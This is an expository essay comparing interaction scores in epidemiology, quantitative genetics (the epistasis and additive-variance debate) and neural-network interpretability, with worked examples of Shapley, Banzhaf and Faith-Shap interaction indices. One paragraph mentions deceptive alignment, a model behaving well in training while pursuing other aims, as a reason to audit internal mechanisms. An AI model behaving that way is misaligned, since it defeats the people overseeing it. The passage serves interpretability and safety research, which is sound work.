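# Statistical Interaction Measures and the Mechanisms of Neural Networks

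## What an interaction score is and what it might mean

An interaction score measures how far the joint effect of two or more factors departs from the sum of their separate effects. Epidemiologists compute such scores for smoking and asbestos, geneticists for pairs of genes, and machine-learning researchers for the words in a prompt or the internal parts of a neural network. The arithmetic is much the same in each field, but it is harder to determine what a score implies about how the system works. Geneticists have argued over this question for about a century in their work on epistasis, the interaction of genes.

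The smallest case has two factors, each present or absent, and so four outputs.

| | Second factor absent | Second factor present |
|---|---|---|
| First factor absent | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| First factor present | 0.3 | 0.9 |

With neither factor present, the output is 0.1. The first factor alone raises it by 0.2, and the second alone raises it by 0.3. If these effects simply added up, the output with both factors would be 0.6. The actual output is 0.9. The difference of 0.3 is the *interaction contrast*, which is the output with both factors present, minus each output with only one present, plus the output with neither.

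0.9 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3

The first factor adds 0.2 when the second is absent and 0.5 when it is present, so the contrast is 0.3. A negative contrast would mean that the two factors together add less than the sum of their separate effects. There are several competing formulas for larger sets of factors, but they build on contrasts like this one. Many of them descend from the Shapley value, a rule for sharing credit in cooperative games.

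### Three readings of the same number

The natural inference from a score of 0.3 is that the factors work together, meaning that some part of the system takes in both and does something that neither triggers alone. We call this a real combination. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) defines the idea precisely for epidemiology, where it means that some individuals would develop a disease if they had both exposures but not if they had just one. The tutorial distinguishes this mechanistic interaction from statistical interaction, and holds that data support inferring the mechanism from the statistics only in some cases.

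A curved scale can produce the same table with no combination beyond addition. Suppose the two factors feed a hidden running total that starts at 0. The first adds 1 and the second adds 1.5, so both together give 2.5. A curve that turns 0, 1, 1.5 and 2.5 into 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 then gives exactly the table above. Such a curve exists for any two-by-two table whose lowest output comes with neither factor and whose highest comes with both, so four numbers of this kind cannot rule it out. The curve can be simple, since taking the fourth root of each output shrinks the contrast from 0.3 to about 0.001. The *output scale*, meaning the units in which the researcher records the output, therefore affects whether there is an interaction to explain.

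Real data behave this way too. In the lung cancer figures that VanderWeele and Knol use, the risk is 0.0011 for people with neither exposure, 0.0067 with asbestos alone, 0.0095 with smoking alone and 0.0450 with both. The contrast is 0.0299, clearly positive. In ratios, though, smoking multiplies the risk by 8.6 and asbestos by 6.1, while both together multiply it by 40.9, which is less than the product of the two. The interaction is positive on one scale and negative on the other. If both factors have any effect at all, there must be an interaction on at least one of these two scales, so the bare statement that two things interact is close to empty. (The choice of scale isn't always arbitrary. Someone deciding whose homes to clear of asbestos first should look at differences in risk, because those count lives.)

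*Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* (Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) measures how often the choice of scale matters in practice. It tests whether the effects of polygenic scores, which sum many small genetic effects into one prediction, differ between men and women. Across 32 traits, it found 188 significant interactions. Of these, 23.4% were no longer significant after taking the logarithm of the trait, and 46.3% were no longer significant under some power transformation. For height, the interaction was highly significant in centimetres (p = 2 × 10⁻²⁹) but not in log-centimetres (p = 0.09). Losing significance is weaker than falling to zero, but the pattern is hard to dismiss. Some interactions do survive every rescaling that preserves order, because the factor raises the output in one setting and lowers it in another.

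The score may also be an artifact of the data, the estimator or the procedure for removing factors. Each cell of the table is usually an estimate. If each has an independent standard error of 0.1, the contrast has a standard error of 0.2, and a score of 0.3 is unremarkable. More data reduces the noise but not the bias, and Costantino and colleagues point out that studies of very large cohorts have enough statistical power to pick up subtle technical artifacts. With neural networks, the bias often comes from the "absent" cells. A network has to receive some input, so the researcher replaces the missing factor with a blank token or an average. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that such unrealistic inputs can push a model outside the range of data it learned from. Any resulting distortion in a cell changes the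 score by the same amount.

A single score can contain some of each: a real combination, exaggerated by the scale, with noise on top.

### From a prompt to next-token probabilities

A language model splits its prompt into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on bringing interpretability tools to non-experts, reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then updates the vector at each position in the text. The running vector at one position is the *residual stream*.

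Two kinds of component update the streams. *Attention heads* move information between positions. A head computes weights over the current and earlier positions, uses them to form a weighted mix of information from those positions' streams, and adds the result to the current position's stream. An *MLP* (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward block) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. A component's *activations* are the numbers it outputs for a given input. After the last layer, another matrix converts the final stream into a score, called a *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. *Softmax* converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

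Because every component adds its output to the stream, Ferrando and colleagues can write the logit of any token as a plain sum:

logit = (last prompt token's own vector) + (all attention heads) + (all MLPs)

where each term stands for that part's contribution after the final matrix. (The sum leaves out a normalization step that rescales the stream.) It would be easy to conclude that nothing in a language model interacts. But each term depends on what earlier components have already written to the stream, so changing an early head can change the contribution of a late one, and real combinations live inside the terms. Softmax then adds a curve at the very end, even where the terms do simply add.

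Researchers study interactions through interventions such as *ablation*. They remove an input token or an internal component, or replace it with a neutral value such as zero or an average activation, and then record how the output changes.

*Activation patching* replaces a component's activation on one prompt with its activation on another. In Lincroft and colleagues' example, the researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", saves one activation, and inserts it at the same place during a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer shifts from Rome to Paris, that activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts.

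Either technique gives the researcher a *value function*, which assigns to each subset of the model's tokens or components the number recorded when only that subset stays intact. That number may be a logit, a difference between two logits, a log-probability or a probability. The four entries in the opening table form a value function for two factors.

The interaction score does reflect a real combination in a hypothetical circuit from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024). A circuit is a group of components that together produce one behaviour, and this one completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a single unit in the next MLP combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". If the unit responds only when both words are present, neither word has an effect alone, so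 the interaction contrast equals the whole effect. Heimersheim and Nanda note that real circuits are much messier.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the interaction contrast also appears in ordinary activation patching of one component. The opening table can illustrate this if the first factor is whether the component has its activation from the original prompt, and the second is whether the rest of the model runs on that prompt or an altered one. Replacing the component's original activation in an otherwise intact run lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.4, an apparent effect of 0.5. Restoring it in an otherwise altered run raises the output from 0.1 to 0.3, an apparent effect of 0.2. The difference between these two effects, 0.3, is the interaction contrast. Depending on the direction of the patch, a researcher who tests components one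 at a time is therefore still measuring interactions.

### What a claim can be about

Even if a score is based on plenty of data, a defensible scale and sensible blanks, a claim based on it must still specify what it is about. For the idiom "break a leg", the claim may be that the words mean something together in English that they don't mean apart, which concerns the process that generated the data. It may be that a trained model's output depends on the words jointly, which concerns the model's input-output function. Or it may be that certain heads and MLPs inside the model bring the words together, which concerns the internal computation that implements the function. Evidence for one of these claims isn't automatically evidence for the others.

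Work on explaining predictions also distinguishes between the data and the model. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) traces a controversy over Shapley values to this distinction. To score a feature, a researcher has to decide how to handle the features left out. One option sets the known features by intervention, which is faithful to the model, even on inputs that would never occur. The other draws the missing features from what is likely given the known ones, which is faithful to the data. The paper works through a credit-risk model and a problem in biological discovery, and a different option does better in each. It concludes that the choice depends on the application. This seems right, since a rejected borrower wants to know about the model, while a biologist mostly wants to know about biology.

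The gap between the function and the internal computation is wider. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) construct two small networks, one with feedback loops and one a simple chain. For every input, the two networks' outputs at the moment of response follow the same statistics, so no number of input-output trials at that moment can separate them. Recording one interior unit separates them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. The same team trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer had two members in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

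A researcher computes interaction scores for tokens by blanking parts of the input and recording the output. Two networks that give the same outputs on all the original and blanked inputs get identical scores, so token scores alone can't distinguish between different internal computations that implement the same function.

*Mechanism*, from here on, means the steps by which the parts of a system produce its output, as opposed to the mapping from inputs to outputs. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field uses the word more loosely, but they describe networks in a similar way, with learned parameters that implement an algorithm and different parts that carry out different steps. They mention a small transformer that learned to do modular addition (clock arithmetic) using Fourier transforms, whereas people would carry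 digits. Both methods give the same sums through mechanisms that have almost nothing in common.

Examining a network's internals doesn't always identify a single explanation either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that more than one explanation met the same criteria for validity at every stage of the interpretability process it examined. Narrow claims are easier to confirm than complete explanations. For language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues registered 223 claims about circuits, each stating that some set of heads, no larger than a given size, is enough to carry the answer. They certified 220 of these claims by intervention.

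### Why the answer matters

Researchers already use these scores, for example to find circuits. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by both directions of patching in GPT-2 medium, an older OpenAI model. On a task of completing a sentence with the right name, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.15. Anyone who keeps only the top heads from one ranking is making a decision about interactions, whether or not they realize it.

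Interaction scores can also be used to audit individual answers. Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem with the moral dilemma removed, so that one answer was plainly correct. The model got it right 8% of the time. A method that scores each word separately attributed the error to "trolley", but replacing that word with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. SPEX, their method for finding large interactions among many inputs, identified both occurrences of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four words brought the failure rate close to zero. This is good evidence about the model's input-output function, but it doesn't show what the model does between reading those words and getting the answer wrong.

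This difference matters for safety work. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that behavioural measures are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other aims. An auditor who mistakes a fact about the function for a fact about the mechanism would miss the very failures that make it worthwhile to look inside the model.

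The boldest use of interaction scores is to argue that models hold linguistic or symbolic structure. In *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) found that pairs of tokens often interact more strongly inside idioms, and that in BERT, a model trained to fill in blanked words, tokens interact more when they are close in the sentence's grammatical structure. They suggest that BERT's nonlinear structure is more overtly hierarchical than that of GPT-2, which predicts text from left to right. That may be right, but they recorded outputs after softmax and replaced removed words with padding tokens, so the nonlinearity of softmax or the padding could have contributed to the pattern. And since the scores come only from inputs and outputs, a hierarchy in them would describe the function BERT computes, and wouldn't by itself show that BERT's internal steps are hierarchical.

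## The genetics dispute over statistical and biological epistasis

Geneticists have used the word *epistasis* for more than a century, with at least three meanings. William Bateson, an early champion of Mendel's laws of inheritance, coined it around 1908. Phillips (1998), in *The Language of Gene Interaction*, translates it as "standing upon" and says Bateson meant it for cases in which one gene hides the effect of another. Cordell (2002), in *Epistasis*, illustrates this with two genes for hair colour in mice. Each gene comes in two versions, or *alleles*, and a mouse carries two copies of each gene.

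| | No G allele | One or two G alleles |
|---|---|---|
| No B allele | White | Grey |
| One or two B alleles | Black | Grey |

Any mouse with a G allele is grey, so its coat colour does not show which alleles it has at gene B. This makes gene G epistatic to gene B. The reverse is not true, because coat colour shows whether a mouse has a G allele regardless of its alleles at B.

The statistician R. A. Fisher gave epistasis its second meaning ten years later. Bateson's school studied traits that fall into distinct classes, while a rival school, the biometricians, studied traits that vary continuously, such as height. Fisher's *The Correlation between Relatives on the Supposition of Mendelian Inheritance* (1918) reconciled the two by showing that many Mendelian genes acting together would produce the continuous variation and family resemblances that the biometricians had measured. Fisher replaced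 each gene's effects with the best-fitting straight line, a fixed amount per allele, and added up the lines. He called any departure from this sum that arises between genes "epistacy". For statistical purposes, he wrote, the residue acts "in much the same way as an arbitrary error introduced into the measurements".

Masking produces a departure of this kind, but many other patterns do too, so Fisher's term covers far more than Bateson's. Bateson's masking is also a property of particular genotypes, whereas Fisher's departure is a property of a population, because the best-fitting line depends on how common each genotype is. Fisher was aware of this difference, and on his first page he warned against loose talk of a "percentage of causation" that confuses the individual with the population. Geneticists later dropped the separate word *epistacy* and used *epistasis* for both ideas. *Link Functions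 in Multi-Locus Genetic Models* calls the two concepts analogous but not the same, and says the blurred language has not helped.

### Three kinds of epistasis

Phillips later distinguished three meanings of the word, and Cordell used the distinction in a 2009 review of methods for detecting gene interactions. *Functional epistasis* means that gene products act on each other, as when two proteins bind. *Compositional epistasis* means that one variant's effect depends on another variant in a given genotype, as in the mouse table. *Statistical epistasis* means that the combined effect of variants in a population differs from the sum of their separate effects.

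Compositional epistasis also depends on a choice of genetic background, so it isn't simply the true interaction that statistical epistasis approximates. Fixing the background amounts to choosing a population in which all other genes have a frequency of 0% or 100%, and a different background may give a different answer. Biologists who map the effects of mutations in proteins disagree over a similar question, whether to measure from one reference sequence or from an average over many. Phillips made a related point in 1998, when he argued that models that build up a trait from the effects of particular genotypes are still statistical abstractions and are no closer to the physiology than Fisher's averages.

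Cordell's main warning is that researchers generally cannot interpret the result of a statistical test biologically, because quite different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of data. She cites work on pairs of risk factors in which five different causal mechanisms all led to risks that multiply. The pattern also depends on the scale of the trait, as it did for smoking and asbestos. She thinks statistical modelling can help explain mechanism mainly when the researcher already has a fairly detailed biological model to test.

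Biological definitions of epistasis have problems too. Suppose people get a disease if they have a risky genotype at either of two genes. Geneticists usually say there is no epistasis here, because the genes seem to cause the disease by separate routes. But Cordell points out that this case fits the definition of masking, since the second gene has no visible effect in someone who is already ill because of the first. In the terms of the opening section, the outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 1 and the interaction contrast is −1, which is a large interaction even if the two routes never meet inside the body.

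In the 2009 review, Cordell also gave the converse warning that proteins probably interact all along the pathways that lead to disease, but researchers may not detect a statistical interaction. Detection is harder still when the measured variants are only markers near the true causes. Imperfect markers can also make interactions appear where none exist, which geneticists call phantom epistasis. In a letter responding to the review, Wang, Elston and Zhu complained that data-mining tools had led researchers to hunt for statistical interactions for their own sake.

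### Why most genetic variance is additive

The longest-running part of the dispute is about variance, the average squared distance of individuals from the population mean. Geneticists divide the genetic part of this variance in a fixed order. They first find the sum of per-allele effects that best fits the population, and call the variance of that sum the *additive variance*. They attribute the remaining genetic variance to dominance, which is interaction between the two copies of one gene, and to epistasis.

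Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008), in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, gathered estimates from livestock, laboratory animals and people. Additive variance typically made up over half of the genetic variance, and often close to all of it. They treated this as a paradox, because gene products work in pathways and networks, so one would expect interactions everywhere.

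Hill and colleagues draw some of their evidence from twins. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share half on average, so if genetic effects were purely additive, the correlation between identical twins would be exactly twice that between fraternal twins. Interactions raise this ratio above two because fraternal twins seldom share whole combinations of alleles. Across 86 traits in Australian twins, the average correlation was 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for fraternal twins, a ratio of two. A shared upbringing lowers the ratio, so it could in principle hide the interactions, and two correlations aren't enough to estimate additive effects, interactions and shared upbringing separately. Hill and colleagues consider an exact cancellation possible but unlikely.

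About 80% of the genetic variance in the number of bristles on a fruit fly is additive, yet detailed molecular studies of the trait have found substantial epistasis. Hill and colleagues considered two explanations for the general pattern of mostly additive variance. Either genes seldom interact functionally, or they do interact but allele frequencies in natural populations keep the interaction variance small. They pursued the second explanation.

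### One mechanism in three populations

A small example shows how frequencies can do this. Take a *haploid* organism, which has one copy of each gene, and a trait that appears only when two variants are both present. Each variant has frequency p in the population, and the two occur independently. Write x₁ = 1 if an individual has the first variant and 0 if not, and likewise x₂ for the second. The trait is then

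y = x₁x₂

The four outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so neither variant has an effect alone, and the interaction contrast is 1 at every value of p.

Now consider what a geneticist would find by studying the first variant in the population. Among individuals who have it, a fraction p also have the second variant and so show the trait. Among those who lack it, nobody does. The average effect of the first variant is therefore p, and by symmetry so is that of the second. Since the trait has an overall frequency of p², the best additive prediction is

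p² + p(x₁ − p) + p(x₂ − p)

and subtracting this from x₁x₂ leaves (x₁ − p)(x₂ − p), the statistical interaction. A variant with frequency p has variance p(1 − p), which gives

additive variance = 2 × p² × p(1 − p) = 2p³(1 − p)

interaction variance = p²(1 − p)²

These add up to the trait's total variance, p²(1 − p²), so the additive share is 2p/(1 + p).

| Frequency of each variant | Individuals with the trait | Additive variance | Interaction variance | Additive share |
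|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81% | 0.1458 | 0.0081 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.1250 | 0.0625 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.0018 | 0.0081 | 18% |

The mechanism is the same in all three rows. At p = 0.9, the additive formula predicts 0.99 for an individual with both variants, 0.09 for one with a single variant and −0.81 for one with neither. The last figure is absurd, but only 1% of the population has neither variant, so the error has little effect on the overall fit. At p = 0.1, the formula predicts 0.19 for individuals with both variants, when the true value is 1. They are also only 1% of the population, but they are the only ones with the trait, so the formula misses most of the trait's variation.

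The total variance also differs greatly between the rows, and Hill and colleagues' argument depends on this. If a trait sums the outputs of many such pairs, half with p = 0.9 and half with p = 0.1, the pairs with p = 0.1 contribute so little variance that 90% of the total is additive, even though the genes in every pair act only in combination. Hill and colleagues found the same pattern across a wide range of models. The frequencies that make the additive share small also tend to make the total variance small, so those genes contribute little to the sum. In theory, mutation and chance produce a U-shaped distribution of allele frequencies, in which most alleles are either rare or nearly universal, and this further favours additive variance.

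One of Hill and colleagues' models represents a real kind of mechanism, a chain of ten enzymes in which two carry mutations. Its expected additive share ranged from 72% to 88%, depending on the size of the mutations and the distribution of allele frequencies. They also analyzed three published cases chosen for their extreme epistasis. With every allele at a frequency of one-half, the additive shares were 11% or less, but under the U-shaped distributions they rose to between 37% and 85%. One exception to the argument is a trait that stays the same until an individual has two recessive copies at each of 100 genes, for which the additive share is practically zero. Hill and colleagues reply that such a trait would not show the resemblance between siblings that geneticists observe.

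The direct evidence for the frequency explanation is weaker than the theory. Crosses between inbred lines put allele frequencies at one-half, so they should show more non-additive variance than ordinary populations do. In maize, the average additive share was 0.50 in such crosses and 0.57 in open-pollinated populations. The difference is in the predicted direction, but Hill and colleagues call it inconclusive. These figures also reflect dominance but not epistasis.

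### The reply: variance is a poor guide to gene action

In *Why epistasis is important for tackling complex human disease genetics*, Mackay and Moore (2014) object that other researchers have used the large additive share to dismiss epistasis. Interacting genes can also generate additive variance, as the example above shows. They also argue that epistasis could help explain why genetic associations often fail to replicate in other populations. In the example, a variant's average effect equals the frequency of its partner, so a study would find an effect of 0.9 in a population where the partner's frequency is 0.9 and an effect of 0.1 where it is 0.1, even though the biology is the same in both.

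They get one detail backwards. They say that if a disease affects only people with two copies of the risk variant at both of two genes, most of the variance will be additive when the variants are rare. With random mating and independent genes, the additive share is 4p³ / [(1 + p)(1 + p²)], where p is the frequency of the risk variant at each gene. This is about 0.4% at p = 0.1 and 85% at p = 0.9. Their broader claim still holds, since Hill and colleagues analysed a mirror image of the same model and found an additive share of 71% to 75% under the U-shaped distributions.

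Huang and Mackay (2016), in *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis*, take the objection further. They trace the large additive share to the order of the calculation. The analysis fits the additive terms first, assigning them as much variance as possible, and leaves the remainder to the epistatic terms. If this procedure revealed how genes act, another kind of term should explain little variance even when fitted first. They tested this by changing the order.

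For a single gene, the standard method codes an individual as 0, 1 or 2, the number of copies of an allele they carry. Huang and Mackay instead used 0, 2 and 2, as if one copy had the full effect of two. They fitted this dominance coding first and gave the additive component only the remaining variance. Even for a perfectly additive gene, the dominance coding captured most of the variance over much of the frequency range. Their formulas imply a share of 2q/(1 + q), where q is the frequency of the other allele. The haploid example gave the same expression, but there an additive description absorbed most of an interaction.

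They then did the same for interactions, with a coding that multiplies the states of two genes. To test all three codings on a more realistic trait, they simulated 5,000 individuals with 1,000 genes, drew the allele frequencies from a U-shaped distribution and set genetics to explain half the variance of the trait. The genes acted additively in some simulations, showed dominance in others, and interacted in pairs in the rest. Each coding almost always captured more than 40% of the genetic variance, whichever kind of gene action produced the data. Among codings that did not match the gene action, the additive one did best, probably because the others require the researcher to know which allele is dominant or which genes form pairs.

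One test used the heights of 5,497 unrelated people. Huang and Mackay assumed, without evidence, that the rarer allele at each site was recessive, and they paired sites at random for the interaction coding. Both codings captured a substantial part of the variance in height, with higher point estimates than the standard additive coding. Random pairs can't all be real partners, so this result is little evidence about how genes affect height. Yet the reasoning used to dismiss epistasis would imply, from the same result, that additive effects don't matter. Huang and Mackay reject both that conclusion and the dismissal of epistasis, and they acknowledge that their alternative codings have no practical use.

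This seems decisive against inferring gene action from shares of variance. It is a weaker objection to Hill and colleagues, who distinguish interaction between genes from interaction in the variance, and whose theory assumes that many of the reported gene interactions are real. The two sides largely agree on the mathematics but differ over what counts as "important". The reply applies most to researchers who took a small epistatic variance as evidence of little epistasis.

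### From a score to a mechanism, in both directions

In the haploid example at p = 0.9, statistical interaction accounts for only 5% of the variance in a trait that depends entirely on having both variants. A small statistical interaction therefore doesn't show that parts work separately.

At p = 0.1, interaction accounts for 82% of the variance, but this doesn't show that the two gene products touch. They might be proteins that bind to each other, or enzymes at different steps of a pathway. In sweet peas, for example, making purple pigment takes two enzymes, and a plant that lacks either has white flowers. The second enzyme works on what the first has made, and the two need not touch. A review of ageing research, *Roles of interacting stress-related genes in lifespan regulation*, makes the same point about survival data, where a statistical interaction may connect two genes through a chain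 of intermediate products. If the measurements are sound, the interaction in the example does show that the trait depends on the variants jointly. Phillips thought that finding an interaction and giving it a general name was insufficient, because the arguments about its significance depend on what kind of interaction it is.

### What the statistical measure is good for

Fisher's approach has lasted because it answers a different question well. A parent passes on one copy of each gene and not its whole genotype, so mating breaks up combinations of alleles while the average effects of single alleles carry over. Additive variance therefore predicts how much offspring resemble their parents and how a population responds to selection. The standard formula is

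response = heritability × selection differential

where *heritability* is additive variance as a share of all variance in the trait, and the selection differential is how far the chosen parents exceed the population average. Among the livestock figures that Hill and colleagues collected, the heritability of weight gain after weaning in beef cattle averaged 0.31. If a breeder chooses parents that gained 20 kg more than average, their calves should gain about 6 kg more. The breeder doesn't need to know a single gene involved, and Huang and Mackay call this the brilliance of the model.

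The same reasoning applies to predicting disease risk across a population. In the haploid example at p = 0.9, a simple additive score explains 95% of the variance even though it gets the mechanism wrong. But the score becomes inaccurate when the population changes. Applied without adjustment where p = 0.1, it would predict −0.81 for the 81% of individuals who have neither variant. Mackay and Moore argue that a population average of each variant's effect is also of little use to a patient with a rare high-risk combination, who wants to know the effect of their own genotype.

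Predictions of the response to selection based on current variant frequencies gradually become outdated, because as selection makes one variant more common, the average effect of its partner changes. Hansen (2013) notes that mathematical analyses and simulations have found strong and varied effects of functional epistasis on the response to selection, over both short and long periods, while quantitative geneticists using the statistical representation have found almost no significant role for gene interaction in evolution. He says these geneticists did not ignore epistasis, since it is built into their models.

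### From genomes to neural networks

The same problem arises in neural networks because many parts contribute to one recorded output, and researchers often report a part's effect as an average over a collection of prompts, much as geneticists average over a population. The haploid arithmetic applies directly to the hypothetical unit from the previous section, which responds only when "Nobel" and "Peace" are both present. Separate effects for the two words explain 95% of the variance in the unit's response if each word independently appears in 90% of the test prompts, but only 18% if each appears in 10%. When a researcher creates the variation by blanking words at random, the fraction of words left intact corresponds to the allele frequency.

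The analogy weakens when it comes to experiments, because researchers can control a network much more closely than an organism. Nobody can re-run a person's life with one allele changed, so human geneticists have to compare people who also differ in thousands of other ways. Work on yeast, worms and flies comes closer, and Mackay and Moore describe experiments that transfer pieces of chromosome between inbred strains and reveal pervasive epistasis. In a network, the same weights and input give the same output every time, apart from small numerical differences on some hardware. A researcher can therefore run a single prompt with two parts intact, with each removed in turn, and with both removed, which fills in all four cells of the table. This measures compositional interaction directly instead of inferring it from variance, although the result still depends on what replaces a removed part.

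Researchers can also inspect every weight in the network. Huang and Mackay believe that only mapping all the relevant genes and working out how each one acts can resolve the controversy over epistasis. A network's parts and connections are all known from the start. Researchers still have to work out what the parts do, but they can check whether one component can affect another at all and then alter the path between them, whereas geneticists usually have to discover that such a path exists.

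Additive variance has a special status in genetics because reproduction passes on alleles and breaks up their combinations. This is the best defence of the additive measure, but it doesn't transfer easily to neural networks, because a trained network's attention heads stay together in the same arrangement when it runs on a new prompt. A sum of separate effects may still predict the network's outputs on prompts like those used to fit it, but inheritance gives no reason to prefer that sum to another description that predicts equally well.

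## How interaction indices are built and why they disagree

Two factors alone have one interaction contrast. Adding a third factor gives the pair two contrasts, one with the third factor absent and one with it present, and the two can differ. A pair among 20 tokens has 262,144 contrasts, one for every combination of the other 18. An *interaction index* is a rule that turns the value function into a score for each set of factors. For a pair, the score is usually a weighted average of its contrasts. The common indices use different weights, so the same pair in the same model can have a positive score under one index and a negative score under another.

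### Contrasts and dividends

Let v(S) be the output when only the factors in the set S are present, |S| the number of factors in S, and n the total number. As a running example, take three inputs and an output of 1 only when all three are present:

v({1, 2, 3}) = 1, and v(S) = 0 for every smaller set S

A unit that responds only to a complete three-word phrase would behave like this.

The contrast for two factors i and j depends on the *background* T, meaning the set of other factors present at the time:

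Δ({i, j}; T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

Mathematicians call this a *discrete derivative*. For a set S of any size, it is

Δ(S; T) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(T ∪ L), summed over all subsets L of S

In the example, the contrast for inputs 1 and 2 is 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0 when input 3 is absent, and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 when it is present.

The simplest index uses only the empty background. Game theorists call the result the *Harsanyi dividend*, and mathematicians call it the Möbius coefficient:

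a(S) = Δ(S; ∅) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S

In the example, every pair has a dividend of 0 and the set of all three inputs has a dividend of 1. For every set S, the dividends of S and all its subsets must add up to v(S). There are as many dividends as outputs, so this condition has exactly one solution and the dividends lose no information.

There is one dividend for every subset of tokens, so twenty tokens have more than a million. Most researchers want scores only for single tokens and pairs. Indices that stop at pairs disagree because they handle the dividends of larger sets differently.

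### Five more indices and what singles them out

The Shapley value scores single factors. It adds the factors one at a time in a random order, credits each with the change it makes, and averages over all orders. Four axioms together determine it:

- *Linearity*: the scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of their scores.
- *Symmetry*: interchangeable factors get equal scores.
- *Dummy*: a factor that never changes the output gets 0.
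- *Efficiency*: the scores add up to the output with everything present minus the output with nothing present.

These axioms extend naturally to pairs and larger sets, but many different indices then satisfy them (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022, *Faith-Shap*). Each game-theoretic index below therefore needs a further requirement, and some give up efficiency.

The *Shapley interaction index* averages the contrasts so that every size of background has the same total weight:

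I(S) = Σ [|T|! (n − |S| − |T|)! / (n − |S| + 1)!] Δ(S; T), summed over backgrounds T

Its extra requirement is the recursive axiom, under which a pair's score must equal the first input's score when the second is always present, minus the first input's score when the second is always absent. In the example, if input 2 is always present, inputs 1 and 3 share the credit equally, so input 1 gets 1/2. If input 2 is always absent, input 1 gets 0. The pair of inputs 1 and 2 therefore scores 1/2. The formula gives the same result because it puts a weight of 1/2 on each of the contrasts 0 and 1. The index does not satisfy efficiency, because the three single inputs get 1/3 each, which already accounts for the whole output, and the pairs add another 3/2.

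The *Banzhaf interaction index* gives every background the same weight:

I(S) = (1 / 2^(n − |S|)) Σ Δ(S; T), summed over backgrounds T

The pair again has two backgrounds, so it scores 1/2. This index also satisfies the recursive axiom, but for single factors it reduces to the Banzhaf value, which replaces efficiency with the rule that when two factors are merged, the merged factor's score must equal the sum of their separate scores. In the example, each input has a Banzhaf value of 1/4, and merging inputs 1 and 2 gives an input with a value of 1/2. Shapley values break this rule because the two inputs get 1/3 each but the merged input gets 1/2. The rule is attractive for text, where a tokenizer may split one word into several tokens.

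Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, keep efficiency and drop the recursive axiom. The user chooses a maximum order k, such as 2 for single factors and pairs. Sets smaller than k get their dividends, and sets of size k get

I(S) = (k/n) Σ Δ(S; T) / C(n − 1, |T|), summed over backgrounds T

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. The extra requirement here is that a pure interaction among many factors must add nothing to any of its subsets smaller than k. Everything above order k therefore lands on the sets of size k. The same score comes from putting the factors in a random order and measuring the pair's contrast with only the factors that precede both. Input 3 comes before inputs 1 and 2 in two of the six possible orders, so the pair scores 1/3.

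*Faith-Shap*, the index that Tsai and colleagues propose, comes from a fitting problem. It chooses scores for all sets up to a maximum order ℓ so that the scores inside each set S add up as nearly as possible to v(S). More exactly, it minimizes

Σ μ(S) [v(S) − Σ I(T)]²

where the outer sum runs over all sets S and the inner sum over the subsets T of S with at most ℓ members. The weight μ(S) is proportional to (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) |S| (n − |S|)], and the fit must be exact for the empty set and the full set. Tsai and colleagues prove that this is the only index obtained from such a fit that satisfies all four axioms. For sets of the maximum size, the solution is again a weighted average of contrasts:

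I(S) = [(2ℓ − 1)! / ((ℓ − 1)!)²] Σ [(ℓ + |T| − 1)! (n − |T| − 1)! / (n + ℓ − 1)!] Δ(S; T)

Under this index, a smaller set's score is its dividend plus a correction for the dividends of sets too large to have their own scores. *TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses this form to speed up the calculation.

The order-2 fit for this example can be worked out by hand. By symmetry, each single input has the same score x and each pair has the same score y. The exact fit to the full set requires 3x + 3y = 1, so y = 1/3 − x. The fit predicts x for each one-input set and 2x + y = x + 1/3 for each two-input set, while the true output is 0 in both cases. All six sets have equal weight, so the best fit minimizes x² + (x + 1/3)². The minimum is at x = −1/6, which gives y = 1/2.

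The *Walsh–Fourier coefficient* codes each factor as +1 when present and −1 when absent, and writes the output as a sum of products of these codes. The coefficient for the set S is

w(S) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^(|S| − |S ∩ T|) v(T), summed over all sets T

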